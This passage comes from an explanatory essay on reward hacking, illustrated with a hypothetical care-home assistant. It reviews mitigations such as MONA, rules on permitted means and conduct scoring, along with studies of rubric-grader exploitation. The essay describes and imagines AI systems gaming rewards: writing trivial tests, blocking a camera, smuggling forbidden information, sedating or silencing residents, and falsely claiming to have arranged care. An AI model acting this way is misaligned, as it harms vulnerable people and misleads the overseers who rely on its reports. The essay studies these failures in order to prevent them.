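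*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) has a related proposal for things a system should respond to but not manipulate. In its example, a person stands on a short path, and an agent can push the person into the river to get past. The agent plans as though the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing has no value and the agent takes the long way round. An assistant could treat residents' wishes the same way. It would adapt when a resident changes her mind but gain nothing by causing the change. It could still change her mind by accident, since its objective does not penalize that.

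### Short planning with a person's approval

Gaming often takes more than one step. The assistant gets no reward for telling the woman that complaints upset the staff, but it is rewarded the next day when her rating drops. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which removes the reward for such preparation.

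Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it. Under MONA, an action receives its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the results, of how much the action will help later. A nurse could approve of calling the dentist even though the benefit comes next week, and disapprove of the remark about complaints. The assistant can therefore learn to act with foresight, but it relies on the nurse's judgment of what will help later.

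In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. It earned more measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on tests the researchers had kept out of training. In a simulation called Camera Dropbox, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera, but could earn extra reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original project's published data that agents gamed the task 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA.

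The approval in that comparison came from a perfect overseer. Heath also trained models to predict approval, which is closer to what a care home could use. He observed no gaming, but the best agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it had little chance to learn either the task or the cheating.

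MONA doesn't prevent gaming that takes only one step. If an assistant orders a sedative and the rating falls within the same step, it gets its reward unless the nurse overseeing it objects. It also still has a reason to make its proposals sound good to her. MONA also requires her to base approval on her judgement of the plan, not on later results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on simulated outcomes in a loan-approval task, the model again learned to smuggle in forbidden information about applicants' nationality. They consider monitoring enough for present systems and don't recommend MONA for them, because MONA also prevents a system from learning good strategies that people don't understand. This drawback matters less in a care home, where a nurse can understand most of what would help.

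### Rules on permitted means

An operator can also forbid some actions regardless of their effect on the score. "No sedation without consent" is the most important rule here, though in the budget calculation a ban on sedation led the optimizer to silence most residents instead. *Correlated Proxies* objects more generally that constraints move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints.

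The rule is stronger when something outside the assistant enforces it. The pharmacy's software could refuse any sedating prescription that lacks either a doctor's signature or a consent form obtained by someone other than the assistant. It would need an exception for emergencies such as seizures, and the auditor should count how often staff use that exception. If that count triples after the assistant is introduced, the exception has probably become the usual route to sedation.

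### Scoring conduct instead of distress

All these designs still reward the assistant for a low distress score. The operator could drop that score from training and instead grade the assistant on its behavior, such as whether it asked where the pain was, called the dentist and told the truth. The assistant would then get no reward because a resident's face is slack or the resident is asleep, and no penalty when a necessary appointment upsets someone.

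OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a large example. With help from more than 170 mental health experts, the company wrote guides to good and bad responses to people in distress and trained an update of GPT-5 to follow them. It estimates that responses falling short of the guides became 65–80% less common. The table shows how often such conversations occur and how the October model compared with older ones on difficult test conversations.

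| Subject | Weekly users showing possible signs | Automated score, before and after | Fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The automated tests show a larger improvement than the clinicians' ratings do. On psychosis and mania, the failure rate in the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, an 89% reduction, while clinicians found a 39% reduction. The two comparisons use different older models, so the figures needn't match, but the design of the automated tests is another reason to discount their results. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and that language models graded the answers.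 A new model that failed just as often overall, but on different cases, would also score better on such a test.

Clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of responses, so even a perfect copy of one clinician's judgement would often differ from another's. More importantly, these figures measure what the model wrote, not whether users felt better, called a friend or saw a doctor.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a further update. Its results also come from internal tests of conduct. In long test conversations where risk emerged gradually, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% and 52% respectively. The practical meaning of these figures depends on the starting rate, since a 50% improvement could take the rate of safe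 responses from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The update also gives the model short notes, written by another model, about earlier warning signs. In tests, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A care assistant could use similar notes to remember that a resident mentioned her tooth last week, but an error in them would mislead it.

### How a system can game a conduct score

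A conduct score is another proxy, and training can exploit the grader's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to answer medical and science questions. A grader model checked each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models later checked the same answers without influencing the training.

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the model got credit for newly meeting many medical criteria that it hadn't met. All three panel models rejected 39% of the grader's new credits early in training and 65% by the end. The grader's score kept rising while the panel's levelled off. With a better grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

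The graders' most common mistake was to give full credit for half of a criterion. If the operator's criterion is "asks where it hurts and arranges treatment", an assistant could learn that asking is enough. Graders also credited things the answer only implied. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that model graders can favour long answers, flattery, and answers that certify their own quality. An assistant that writes "I've made sure someone will look at your tooth" might therefore get credit without calling anyone, so the grader should check the telephone record.

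Better grading doesn't correct a bad list of criteria. Even with the stronger grader, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges who rated overall quality preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. All the judges were language models, so this is better evidence that the two ways of judging conflict than that the answers got worse. A care assistant trained on a similar list might ask a woman every recommended question when she only needs one telephone call.

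Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem without a panel. They compared how the model answers with and without seeing the criteria. The difference stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training grader's score didn't reveal the problem, because it peaked at or near the end of every run.

The best combination for the care home is probably to train on conduct and audit outcomes. Training on conduct removes the direct reward for a quiet resident, and the audit shows whether apparently good conduct helps anyone. An operator who can do only a little checking should pair independent interviews with a count of waking hours, because each detects a failure that the other can miss.

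| Measure | Failure it addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Measures kept out of training | Both, if they include waking life and contact with others | Selecting versions by them spoils them |
| Independent interviews | Measure failure | Sincere answers that the assistant has shaped |
| Waking hours and activity | Target failure | Dulled feeling in people who stay awake |
| Causes resolved | Both | Causes that never reach the list |
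| Withdrawal of the assistant | Both | Lasting changes in what people expect |
| Consent beforehand | Target failure | People who can't consent, or who later change their minds |
| Quantilizers | Both, if the trusted distribution rarely includes the failure | Repeated choices |
| Penalties for departing from trusted care | Both, if the trusted care is good | Little improvement when the proxy is weak |
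| Scores the assistant can't gain by influencing | Mainly measure failure, and target failure through reshaped wishes | Sedation still pays |
| MONA | Both, for plans of several steps that the overseer would reject | One-step gaming |
| Rules on means | Target failure if they restrict sedation, measure failure if they forbid altering records | Means that nobody listed |
| Conduct scoring | Both, as far as the criteria cover them | The conduct score can itself suffer measure failure |
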